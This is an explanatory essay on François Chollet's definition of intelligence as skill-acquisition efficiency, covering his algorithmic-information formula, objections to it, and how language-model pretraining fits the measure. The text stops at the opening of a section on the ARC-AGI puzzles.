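# Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC-AGI benchmark results

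## Skill, learning and the argument against scaling

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. By this definition, a system is more intelligent the more efficiently it turns its existing knowledge and its experience while learning into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Chollet also published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles meant to measure this efficiency in machines. For five years computer programs did badly on the puzzles, and people who doubted that ever larger language models would become generally intelligent cited the low scores. In December 2024, a newer kind of language model began to score highly, first on the original puzzles (now called ARC-AGI-1) and by 2026 on two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. How much these scores weaken the doubters'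 case depends on how one defines intelligence and on exactly what the doubters claimed.

### Two ideas of intelligence

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined the field in 1968 as the science of getting machines to do things that would take intelligence if a person did them. This definition treats intelligence as a collection of skills, such as playing chess or translating, and implies that a machine with enough of them would achieve the field's goal. According to Chollet, many early researchers expected to build such a machine by writing human skills as rules and storing human knowledge in databases. Until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often did not mention learning.

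The rival idea is that intelligence lies in the ability to pick up new skills, whatever they turn out to be. Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He pictured the child's brain as a notebook fresh from the shop, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." John McCarthy, another founder of the field, leaned the same way. Chollet cites a paraphrase of McCarthy's view on which AI means making machines do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". McCarthy did not think the field had got far with this. It was obvious in 1958 and again in 1971 that AI programs lacked generality, he wrote in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), and the problem remained almost as unsolved as ever. (His own remedy, Chollet notes, was better knowledge bases, which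 sounds more like Minsky's camp than Turing's.)

Psychologists had made a similar distinction in people. In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into fluid ability, a general capacity to perceive relations among things whether new or familiar, and crystallized ability, which consists of habits of judgement long established in a particular field. Brown, in *Hebb and Cattell* (2016), uses the two men's letters to trace the idea to Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who had tested patients after brain surgery. One patient's measured IQ rose from 83 to 94 after the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed both his frontal lobes. Hebb and Penfield concluded that the available tests could not detect the damage. Hebb came to think that a person may need intellectual power to find a better way of doing something, but not to keep doing it. Cattell likewise held that crystallized ability forms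 through the use of fluid ability and afterwards works without it.

The best-known attempt to get both ideas into one sentence comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who gathered some seventy definitions from psychologists and AI researchers. Their list, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), has entries about doing well at many tasks alongside Roger Schank's "Intelligence means getting better over time." In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they boiled the lot down to this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

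$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment that gives rewards and that a computer could in principle simulate, such as a coin-guessing game or chess. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, capped at 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. $E$ is the set of all such environments.

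Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this measure. Chess contributes only one term with a small weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but can't be used as a test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, from which Legg and Hutter derive the weights.

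Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence has to do with adapting quickly, because coping with a hard problem at once is a matter of experience, and coping with it after unlimited time may take only blind trial and error. But their sum doesn't account for how an agent became competent. Suppose a programmer hand-coded the solutions to a million simple environments into an agent. In those environments, it would collect at least as much reward as an agent that had to work them out, and probably more, since it would spend no time exploring. Wang's definition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes, by contrast requires a system to adapt while short of knowledge and resources. Chollet goes further and discounts skill by the knowledge and experience that went into it.

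### Buying skill

Chollet's reasons are clearest in the case of chess. In the 1970s, many researchers thought chess required the whole range of rational thought. The psychologist Allen Newell wrote that it involved planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, among other things, and researchers hoped a machine champion would need these abilities too. According to Chollet, when Deep Blue won, researchers had mainly learned how to build a machine that plays chess.

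The mistake was to apply to programs an inference that works for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that she could have applied to many other things. Her play is therefore good evidence that she has those abilities. A program's play is not, because somebody else may have done the learning. Hernández-Orallo writes in *AI Evaluation* (2014) that it was the research team behind Deep Blue, with the help of a powerful computer, that defeated Kasparov. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it.

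Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill for a system in two ways. They can build in priors, which are task-relevant information the system has before it meets the task, as Deep Blue's team did. Or they can supply experience, which is task-relevant information the system receives while learning, in quantities no human could get through. His example of the second is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each and, given a new situation, finds the nearest stored one. Such a table can master any video game if someone fills it densely enough, but it gets no better at handling situations unlike its entries, because the rule for judging nearness never changes.

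Chollet's real-life example is OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it.

The historian Pamela McCorduck expressed an old complaint about arguments of this type when she observed that every time somebody got a computer to do something clever, a chorus of critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that the cleverness was real but belonged to the programmers, and that people mistake the product of intelligence for the process because the two come together in humans. He can't quite use this reply to dismiss every success, because he also says that no single task demonstrates intelligence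 unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range, which commits him to taking success on such a test seriously.

Chollet's argument that data can "buy" skill shows that skill can rise while the ability to generalize stays the same, but not that this happens in every system that learns from a lot of data. The lookup table is an especially favorable example for him because its designer decided in advance what counts as similar.

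### Degrees of generalization

Chollet informally defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and he distinguishes several degrees of it. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation has none, because it faces no uncertainty. Local generalization, or robustness, is the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind after training on a dense sample of such cases, as when a classifier that has seen many labelled photographs of cats and dogs sorts a new one. Broad generalization, or flexibility, covers a whole domain, including situations that the system's makers did not foresee. A robot that could enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside biology.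 He thought that even the most advanced AI systems of the time arguably fell short of broad generalization.

By "generality" Chollet means extreme generalization within the range of tasks that humans deal with. He does not set universal intelligence as the goal at the top of his scale, unlike Legg and Hutter, who wanted a measure free of human bias. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialized. People are close to optimal at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a plane, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

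System-centric generalization concerns situations that the system itself has not encountered. Developer-aware generalization, which is much harder to show, concerns situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric analogies of the sort found in IQ tests. Even when a puzzle was new to ANALOGY, Evans already knew that type of puzzle and had coded a method for solving it. Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't help as long as the developers know what the tasks are. Chollet concludes that a test of general ability needs tasks unknown to both the system and its developers. He adds that humans meet both standards, since people today handle situations that never came up during the evolution that shaped them.

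### Language models and the scaling critique

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, that takes a piece of text and estimates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next word slightly more likely. Scaling means doing this with more weights, more text and more computing power. Prediction error falls quite smoothly as all three grow, which is a large part of why companies were willing to pay for larger models. It is harder to forecast which abilities will come with a given drop in error.

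Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers. It therefore uses a lot of computation at test time, which means while it is working on a problem rather than during training. Developers can also use test-time computation in other ways, such as generating hundreds of candidate answers and keeping the one that does best when checked.

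Pretraining makes it hard to tell whether a task is new to a model. If a model was trained on much of the public web, its training data may include a published puzzle or a discussion of its solution, and its developers may not know whether it does.

The scaling critique is the claim that training ever larger language models on more data will not by itself yield general intelligence. People have meant two different things by it. In the weak form, larger pretraining alone is not enough, and the missing ingredient might be reinforcement learning, search at test time, or an idea nobody has had yet. In the strong form, no system built around a language model can be enough, whatever its developers add. The strong form implies the weak one, but not vice versa.

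Chollet's 2019 paper is closer to the weak form. He held that the deep learning systems of the day (those built on many-layered neural networks) generalized only locally and were conceptually similar to his lookup table, and that more data would not take them beyond what the data covered. But he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalize more strongly. He asked anyone who claimed this to measure it, accounting for priors and experience, instead of citing another win over a human champion.

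The argument against scaling depends on whether a large language model resembles the table. A defender of scaling can answer that a neural network learns how to measure the similarity between situations, so more data may improve that measure, whereas the table's designer had to fix it in advance. The 2019 argument does not rule this out. The question is empirical, and testing models on unfamiliar tasks is a reasonable way to investigate it.

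Both forms also use the phrase "general intelligence", which again raises the choice between skill and learning. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Aguilera Briones checked the claim that current systems already have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a definition based on performance, and failed under one based on skill acquisition. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, without outside checks, so this is better read as a worked illustration than as a finding. It illustrates how the same system can pass or fail depending on what the definition counts.

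The same evidence can affect the two forms of the critique differently. A high score on unfamiliar tasks by a pretrained model that differed from its predecessors only in size would count against both. A high score by a reasoning model counts against only the strong form. Someone who holds the weak form could even welcome it, since reinforcement learning and test-time computation are additions to pretraining. Repeated failure by larger and larger pretrained models supports the weak form but doesn't prove the strong one. As with Deep Blue's victory, a high score wouldn't settle whether either form is right if the developer could get it by training on large numbers of practice puzzles or by having engineers design a solver around the test.

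## Chollet's 2019 definition and the objections to it

Chollet's full definition treats intelligence as a measure of a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. If two learners start with the same relevant knowledge and get the same practice at tasks that neither could have prepared for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Real learners rarely start with the same knowledge, so the formula includes terms for what each one already knew, how much information it took in while learning, and how far the task went beyond its training examples.

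No one can calculate the formula's result for a real system, but its terms help explain disagreements about what an ARC score means. These are often disagreements about which term a resource such as a model's pretraining belongs in, or whether a resource such as a month of computing time belongs in the formula at all.

### Tasks, systems and skill programs

In Chollet's setup, a task generates situations and scores responses to them. If the task is chess, a board position is a situation and a move is a response. The task also gives feedback, which may reveal the score immediately, reveal only part of it, or arrive much later, as when a chess player learns only at the end of the game that a move on turn ten was a mistake. The task's state changes with each response, so a move can affect later situations.

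Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. Intelligence is a property of the system, which responds to situations only through those programs, and skill is a property of the programs. When a neural network is trained to play a video game, the training procedure is the intelligent system, and the finished network, with its weights frozen, is the skill program. A skill program can have working memory, which lets it follow a game in progress, but it gets no further help from the system that made it.

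In each training step, the task generates a situation, and the system writes a skill program without having seen that situation. The program responds, the task scores the response and returns feedback, and the system updates its state. When training ends, the system writes a final program. That program's skill is how well it handles new situations in the evaluation phase, without the system's involvement.

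Chollet uses the term "curriculum" for the whole record of situations, responses and feedback in a training phase. The same system can go through many different curricula for the same task, partly because tasks may involve chance and the system's responses affect what happens next.

Whoever does the measuring has to make some choices beforehand. The scope is the set of tasks that count. For each task $T$ in it, the evaluator sets a skill threshold $\theta_T$ that is good enough, and a value $\omega_T$ that puts skill at different tasks, say chess and cooking, on a common scale. (Chollet also gives a version that uses the highest skill the system can reach in place of a fixed threshold.)

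### Counting information in bits

The formula measures knowledge and difficulty in the same unit, taken from algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of a string, written $H(s)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string. Legg and Hutter call the same quantity $K$. A million zeros have a very low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. A million coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits because there is almost certainly no shorter way to produce them than to list them.

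There is also a relative version, $H(s_1 \mid s_2)$, which is the length of the shortest program that prints $s_1$ when given $s_2$ as input. If $s_2$ is a cookbook and $s_1$ is a new edition with one extra recipe, $H(s_1 \mid s_2)$ is little more than the length of that recipe. If $s_2$ is a telephone directory instead, $H(s_1 \mid s_2)$ is about as large as $H(s_1)$, because the directory doesn't help.

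A program is a string, so this works for programs too. For each task, Chollet takes the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in evaluation and calls it $\mathrm{Sol}$, for solution. Every other term of the formula is a fraction of this program's length.

### Generalization difficulty

Let $\mathrm{TrainSol}$ be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations in a curriculum $C$. Then the generalization difficulty of the task is

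$$GD^{\theta}_{T,C} = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol}^{\theta}_{T} \mid \mathrm{TrainSol}^{opt}_{T,C})}{H(\mathrm{Sol}^{\theta}_{T})}$$

Chollet's generalization difficulty is the share of a task's solution that is left to find once you have the shortest program that fits the training examples. It is zero or nearly zero when that program also works in evaluation, and close to 1 when the program is no help at all.

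Chollet describes the ratio as the fraction of the solution's complexity that the training solution explains, but his equation gives the fraction left unexplained. The equation fits his other remarks, such as that a task has no generalization difficulty if the training solution already works.

He illustrates the idea with a classification task that has three labelled points. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that −0.75 and −0.1 are labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest program that fits might be "answer true if the number is above zero". If the labels in evaluation also follow the sign of the number, the difficulty is zero. If numbers above 1 are also false, the solution needs an extra condition, and the difficulty is roughly the length of that condition as a share of the whole program. The three points don't show that this upper limit exists or that it is 1.

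Other programs fit the same three points. One could store all three and give each new point the label of the nearest. It might do better or worse on new points than the sign rule, but it is longer, so it does not affect the task's generalization difficulty. A learner that always chooses the shortest program consistent with its data can therefore succeed only at tasks with no generalization difficulty. Chollet accepts this and concludes that intelligence is not curve-fitting and that a good learner has to allow for situations its data do not cover. He differs somewhat from Legg and Hutter, who place a preference for simple hypotheses close to the core of intelligence.

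So far the difficulty does not depend on who is learning. That leaves a loophole, because a developer could tell the system about the upper limit of 1 in advance, and the system would then get credit for a leap that it never made. Chollet closes the loophole with a developer-aware form, in which the system's initial state $IS_{t=0}$ is also available at no cost:

$$GD^{\theta}_{IS,T,C} = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol}^{\theta}_{T} \mid \mathrm{TrainSol}^{opt}_{T,C},\; IS_{t=0})}{H(\mathrm{Sol}^{\theta}_{T})}$$

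Whatever the developer built in now makes the task easier by definition. The final measure uses this form.

### Priors and experience

A system's priors for a task are the share of the solution that its initial state supplies:

$$P^{\theta}_{IS,T} = \frac{H(\mathrm{Sol}^{\theta}_{T}) - H(\mathrm{Sol}^{\theta}_{T} \mid IS_{t=0})}{H(\mathrm{Sol}^{\theta}_{T})}$$

Only information relevant to a task counts toward a system's priors for it. Storing an encyclopedia of botany in a chess program adds nothing to its priors for chess. But the system need not be able to use the relevant information. If the solution is stored in a part of its memory that it never reads, its priors are still 1, because a short program could copy the solution out.

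Experience works step by step. At each step $t$ of training, Chollet takes the part of the solution that is missing from the system's current state, and subtracts the part that would still be missing if the newly arrived data were added to that state. He sums these differences over the curriculum and divides by the length of the solution:

$$E^{\theta}_{IS,T,C} = \frac{1}{H(\mathrm{Sol}^{\theta}_{T})} \sum_{t} \Big[ H(\mathrm{Sol}^{\theta}_{T} \mid IS_t) - H(\mathrm{Sol}^{\theta}_{T} \mid IS_t, data_t) \Big]$$

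Data that repeat what the system has already absorbed add nothing to this sum. Data it received but did not retain count again when repeated, because they are just as informative the second time. Two systems can therefore be given identical lessons and accumulate different amounts of experience, and a forgetful system's experience can exceed 1, which is impossible for priors.

Neither quantity depends directly on the number of examples or the hours of practice. A million nearly identical photographs of cats may amount to very little experience for a system that learned all it could from the first thousand.

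### The full measure

Put together, the intelligence of a system over a scope is

$$I_{IS,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur^{\theta}_T} P_C \cdot \frac{GD^{\theta}_{IS,T,C}}{P^{\theta}_{IS,T} + E^{\theta}_{IS,T,C}} \right]$$

The main part of the formula is the fraction on the right, which divides how far the task requires the system to generalize beyond the training examples and its built-in knowledge by all the relevant information the system had or received. The formula sums this fraction over the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, weighting each by its probability $P_C$ (unrelated to the $P$ for priors). It then multiplies each task's sum by the threshold and the task's value to make the results comparable between tasks, and averages them.

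Chollet describes the result as a kind of conversion rate. A system has information about some of the situations it might face, and the measure reflects how many of the others it can handle using that information.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. There is a single task whose solution is 100 bits long, the threshold and the value are both 1, and each system has only one possible curriculum.

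| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalization difficulty (GD) | Score, GD/(P+E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three systems reach the threshold, so an ordinary benchmark would score them equally. System A starts with 20 bits of the solution and acquires another 40 during training. System B starts with the same 20 bits but retains so little from its first pass through the training material that it needs a second. System C has an intelligence of zero under Chollet's definition because its developer wrote the solution into it.

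C gets zero only because of the developer-aware form. The plain form ignores what the developer put in, so the difficulty is the same for every system. Here it would be at least 0.4, because removing the initial state can only leave more of the solution missing. B and C would then tie, since priors and experience add up to 1 for each.

A's priors and experience total only 60 bits, but the solution takes 100. A deterministic computation can't add information about the solution that was absent from its inputs. If A were deterministic and found exactly the shortest solution, its priors and experience would have to total at least 100 bits, or 1 as a fraction of the solution's length, ignoring small constants. A total of 0.6 is possible only if A made some lucky random choices or reached the threshold with a different program. Chollet's setup allows both. But for a deterministic system that finds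 the shortest solution, the score can't exceed the generalization difficulty, and it falls further if the system receives the same information more than once.

### Why nobody can calculate it

*On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024), a dialogue between a logician and his former student, criticizes the definition's mathematics because no algorithm can compute $H$ for every string. Any program that prints a string gives an upper limit on the string's complexity, but in general there is no way to rule out a shorter program. Approximation does not help much either, because no computable function always stays within a fixed distance $N$ of $H$. If one did, subtracting $N$ from it would give a computable lower limit on $H$. By a known theorem, any such lower limit has a fixed ceiling, so $H$ would have one too, which is false.

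Legg and Hutter's measure has the same defect, but Gurevich has another complaint that applies to Chollet's in particular. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this because a program of fixed length can translate between any two general-purpose languages, so switching languages changes $H$ by at most a constant. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can greatly change a ratio of two lengths. In Gurevich's example, the missing part of a solution is 1 bit and the whole solution is 100 bits, which gives a generalization difficulty of 1/100. In another language where everything takes a million bits more, the ratio is 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, which is almost 1, the maximum difficulty.

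A million bits is an extreme choice, but the worked example shows that a much smaller change also distorts the scores. If every program in the new language has to begin with the same useless 100-bit header, the top of the fraction grows by 100 bits for each system. The bottom stays the same because it consists of differences between lengths, so the header cancels out. A's score rises from 40/60 (0.67) to 140/60 (2.33), B's from 0.40 to 1.40, and C's from 0 to 1.00. The three stay in the same order, but C, which learned nothing, now scores higher than A did before.

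The student in the dialogue suggests choosing one language with as little built-in information as possible and sticking to it. Gurevich accepts this in principle. Fixing the language makes the definition determinate, but the choice of language is one more judgement for the evaluator to defend, and $H$ remains uncomputable. He also notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, and concludes that it motivates and inspires Chollet's approach but is not really its foundation. That seems fair. The objection rules out reporting anyone's score, but it doesn't undermine the idea that we can infer less from a learner's skill when the learner had more help.

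One can also replace $H$ with something that a computer can calculate. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) consider only tasks that can be performed by simple programs, written as diagrams of ready-made operations joined by arrows. One such program runs a web search, extracts the results and saves them to a file. A system reads a description of the task in English and produces a diagram, and a matching procedure compares it with a reference diagram without running either. They use the same procedure to calculate the generalization difficulty, which depends on how far a task is from its nearest neighbours in the training set. They use these measurements to calculate a score, the g-index, and report it for several well-known language models of the time.

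The g-index shows that a number can be computed, but it has two drawbacks. A system could lose marks for a correct solution with an unexpected structure, although the designers restrict the language partly to make this rare. The designers also decided in advance what makes two tasks similar, which was also the weakness of Chollet's lookup table. Algorithmic complexity avoids this second problem because it allows for every pattern that any program could exploit, but for the same reason it can't be computed.

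Hackett makes a more practical version of the complaint in *The biggest mistake in AI research*. He says one could test efficiency either by fixing a skill level and comparing the resources systems need to reach it, or by fixing the resources and comparing skill. With the first test, engineers would build to the required level by whatever means were available. The second is hardly better, because it is too difficult to tell when two systems of completely different design have used the same amount of resources.

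### Computation, time and energy

The main formula does not include computing power. Two systems with the same priors and experience get the same score if they reach the same threshold, even if one finishes in a second and the other occupies a data centre for a month.

In the section after the formula, Chollet lists other kinds of efficiency that could be added to the definition: the computation needed to produce or run a skill program, time, energy, and the risk involved in gathering experience. He left them out because he thought efficiency with information was the most useful thing for AI researchers to work on in 2019. He also remarks that it often stands in for the others. For example, an animal that learns to avoid a snake after one encounter saves itself both effort and danger.

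The omission would be fatal if a system could get a high score by sheer search, but the simplest kind of search scores zero. Consider a system that tries every possible program, starting with the shortest, and keeps the first one that fits the training examples. With enough computing power, and leaving aside programs that never halt, it would always find the shortest training solution while having almost no priors. By Chollet's definition, this solution works in evaluation only when the generalization difficulty is zero, and then the score is zero too. But a system that generated a huge number of candidates and had a good way of choosing among them could do well on difficult tasks, and the electricity it used would not affect its score.

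Several later versions of the definition do penalize the use of computation or time. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues lower the g-index of a system that used more computation in training. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates Chollet's measure as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors required, which brings in time, a factor the original doesn't measure. Hackett takes Chollet to mean that, among systems with the same skill, the more intelligent one is less complex and uses fewer resources. This is looser than Chollet's formula, which ignores energy and any complexity that has no bearing on the task. Hackett argues that resources matter because humans evolved general intelligence under pressure to economize, whereas a system that can be very wasteful can do without it.

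There is also a good argument for Chollet's omission. ARC's organizers later reported dollars per task and counted actions as measurable stand-ins for efficiency, but the price of computation falls from year to year. If the definition of intelligence included dollars, an unchanged program would become more intelligent whenever electricity got cheaper. Counting elementary operations instead would avoid this, though it would raise the question of how to count a brain's operations.

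### The evaluator's choices

The evaluator chooses the scope, the thresholds and the task values. If one system learns spatial puzzles efficiently and another learns languages efficiently, the evaluator can rank either one higher by adjusting the task values. Legg and Hutter's sum avoids this because the evaluator can choose only the reference machine.

Chollet answers that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, so it is better to state the range openly. In his view, two systems are comparable only if they share the same range. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, follows him and uses the human range as the standard. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

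*On the universal definition of intelligence* argues that this standard leaves unclear which kind of learning a test of learning efficiency should use. People learn continuously, through interaction and mostly without being given correct answers, while most AI systems learn from prepared data in a separate training phase. Taking human behaviour as the standard removes some of the vagueness, but the definition then describes resemblance to humans. Chollet can accept this, since he says openly that he wants to measure human-like intelligence, but it is an objection to citing the definition as a neutral account of intelligence in general, or to applying it to a system whose strengths are very different from ours.

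Aguilera Briones discusses a related objection that the definition, as ARC puts it into practice, ties general intelligence to a single class of abstract puzzles and may measure only aptitude for them. Defenders reply that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must lack something important. He calls the reply reasonable but adds that someone chose how strict to make the definition, and that a strict definition affects the verdict just as a loose one does. The objection applies to the benchmark and not to the formula, which works with any scope, but this is a weak defence because nobody can calculate the formula, and real systems have only ever been judged under the definition by using the benchmark.

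### Knowing and learning

An experienced surgeon may be slower to learn a new skill than she was at twenty, but many people would still say she is at least as intelligent. *On the universal definition of intelligence* raises a similar objection to defining intelligence by learning efficiency. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so such a definition implies that human intelligence declines with age, which is not how people ordinarily use the word.

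Chollet can accept part of the conclusion. An adult brings much more relevant knowledge to most tasks than a child does, and his measure puts this knowledge in the denominator, so the adult scores lower for making the same progress from the same lessons. In Cattell's terms, intelligence under this definition is something like fluid ability, and crystallized ability is one of its products. People who consider crystallized ability part of intelligence will find the definition too narrow, and calculation cannot settle that disagreement.

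The same work raises the problem of learning curves. One student learns quickly at first and slows down near mastery, while another starts slowly and is faster at the end. The formula can still determine which of them learns more efficiently, because the evaluator has to set a threshold and can compare what each student needed to reach it. But the answer may change with the threshold, so a ranking is incomplete without it. The definition does not presuppose a constant rate of learning, since only the total needed to reach the threshold matters.

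*On the universal definition of intelligence* also claims that Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing resources, and that his definition would rank AI systems far above humans because they can memorize hundreds of thousands of items quickly. This misreads the formula, in which relevant information lowers the score wherever it comes from and the speed of memorization plays no part. Chollet designed the denominator to penalize systems that succeed by storing enormous numbers of examples.

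Gurevich has a more basic doubt about whether the broad notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, though he finds it hard to deny that such acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence. He also mentions that others have asked whether the definition captures creativity. He put the definition to Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist with his own formal theory of what he calls educability. Valiant agreed that Chollet has a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. He thinks the ordinary concept of intelligence is so broad that no model could be shown to fit it well, and that anyone who proposes one should say which important phenomenon it captures.

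One possible reply is that "intelligence" has no true meaning for a definition to miss. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes this reply in defense of a rival definition, and notes that no consensus definition exists. It suggests that when people judge intelligence, they first dismiss things with obviously little capacity, such as rocks and rivers, then consider how many different correct responses something gives across different situations, and then discount responses that merely rephrase one another. Both definitions rely on algorithmic complexity, but Chollet's measures how much information a learner needed to acquire its skill, while the rival measures the variety of correct output, so the shared mathematics evidently doesn't settle which of them should be called intelligence.

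This reply answers a critic who insists on the dictionary definition, but not Valiant, who is content for people to define terms as they like and wants to know what the definition is useful for. Chollet's best answer is probably that his definition identifies the ability to cope with tasks nobody prepared you for. If this is a real, single ability, then a system that learns efficiently in one broad range of unfamiliar tasks should tend to learn efficiently in another. This prediction could be false, and testing it requires benchmarks because the formula can't supply the scores.

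### Is pretraining a prior or an experience?

Chollet wrote the definition when AI systems typically learned one task or a family of similar ones. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before it is given a particular puzzle, and it is not obvious where this text belongs in the formula.

Under a literal reading of the 2019 paper, what a model learned in pretraining belongs with its priors, because a system's initial state is its state when training on the task begins, and pretraining is over by then. The examples that come with the puzzle are the experience. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also count previously learned weights as priors in the g-index. But someone who wants to assess the learning method rather than the finished model would start with a network whose weights are still random and count the pretraining text as experience.

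The formula adds priors and experience together, so it may seem that nothing hangs on the choice. Suppose that a puzzle's solution is 100 bits long, and that pretraining supplies 50 bits and the puzzle's own examples the other 50. The denominator is then 1 on either way of counting. The numerator is different, because the developer-aware difficulty leaves out whatever the initial state contains. Say that the shortest program that fits the puzzle's examples leaves 40 bits missing, and that the pretrained weights contain 30 of them. If the initial state is the random network, the difficulty is 0.4 and so is the score. If it is the pretrained model, both are 0.1. One and the same model, solving one and the same puzzle, comes out four times as intelligent on the first way of counting. (This assumes that the training solution has to fit only the puzzle's examples. If it also had to fit the pretraining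 text, the numbers would change again.)

Experiments give some idea of how much general training can contribute. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes chess models trained without the targets for one skill related to king safety. When the researchers restored those targets, the models reached a set level with at most 0.10 to 0.78% of the training data that a new model needed from scratch. The figure rises to between 3.1 and 7.5% when counting fifty preparatory steps that contained none of the missing targets. In the board game Othello, models learned within about eight training steps that a player without a legal move must pass.

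The chess models already had some competence at king safety when the targets returned, although they had never trained on it directly. Counting only the training after that point would make them look extremely efficient. Their general chess training had supplied relevant information, which counts as a prior under Chollet's definition. A model can therefore have large priors for a kind of task that is entirely absent from its training data, so evidence that a puzzle is new to a model does not show that the model had few relevant priors.

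If pretraining counts as experience, language models learn language less efficiently than people do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, starts from the observation that children learn language from far less data than language models do. A defender of the models can reply that evolution shaped the child's brain over a very long time, and that whatever it contributed to language learning belongs among the child's priors. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* allows for this by discounting both the skills that natural selection built into an animal and any structural disposition toward the skill in question. Nobody knows how many bits evolution's contribution would come to. To be consistent, anyone who counts a model's pretraining as priors when it attempts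 a new puzzle must also count everything an adult has learned about shapes and objects since birth.

Chollet's definition also leaves unclear what counts as the "system". He describes an intelligent system as one that produces skill programs. A trained model, with frozen weights and a great deal of skill, fits his description of a skill program fairly well. On this reading the intelligence belongs to the laboratory that trained the model, just as Hernández-Orallo credited Deep Blue's victory to the team that built it. But a language model can also read a few examples of an unfamiliar puzzle, work out a rule and apply it to a new case without any change to its weights. Working out the rule closely resembles producing a small skill program, which would make the model itself an intelligent system.

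Hackett thinks that language models broaden the notion of a developer too. He points out that developers can imagine test items that appear in no published set, so when he judges developer-aware generalization, he counts those items among the cases they have encountered. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of writing about human perception and the design of intelligence tests. In Hackett's view, a developer who builds on such a model shares in what it contains, even without having read any of it.

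Which system to measure depends on what one wants to know. Someone who plans to give a model a job its laboratory didn't foresee needs to know how the model copes by itself, and should treat the model as the system and its weights as priors. Someone who wants to predict how quickly AI companies will master the next kind of task should treat the whole laboratory as the system, including its researchers, computers and earlier models. If a laboratory writes thousands of practice puzzles and trains a model on them, the model's benchmark score may rise while its intelligence, by Chollet's measure, falls, because more of the solution was in place before the test began. Laboratories seldom publish a full account of what went into a model's training, so outsiders usually can't tell how much it was prepared in this way.

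## The first ARC puzzles and the programs that attempted them, 2019 to 2024

Nobody can calculate a system's priors or experience in bits, so in the same 2019 paper Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a test meant to keep both small and roughly equal for everyone who takes it. Its puzzles require only a few pieces of knowledge that nearly all people have, and each comes with a handful of examples. Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. If the design works, a system with a higher score has used the same information more efficiently.

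### What a puzzle looks like

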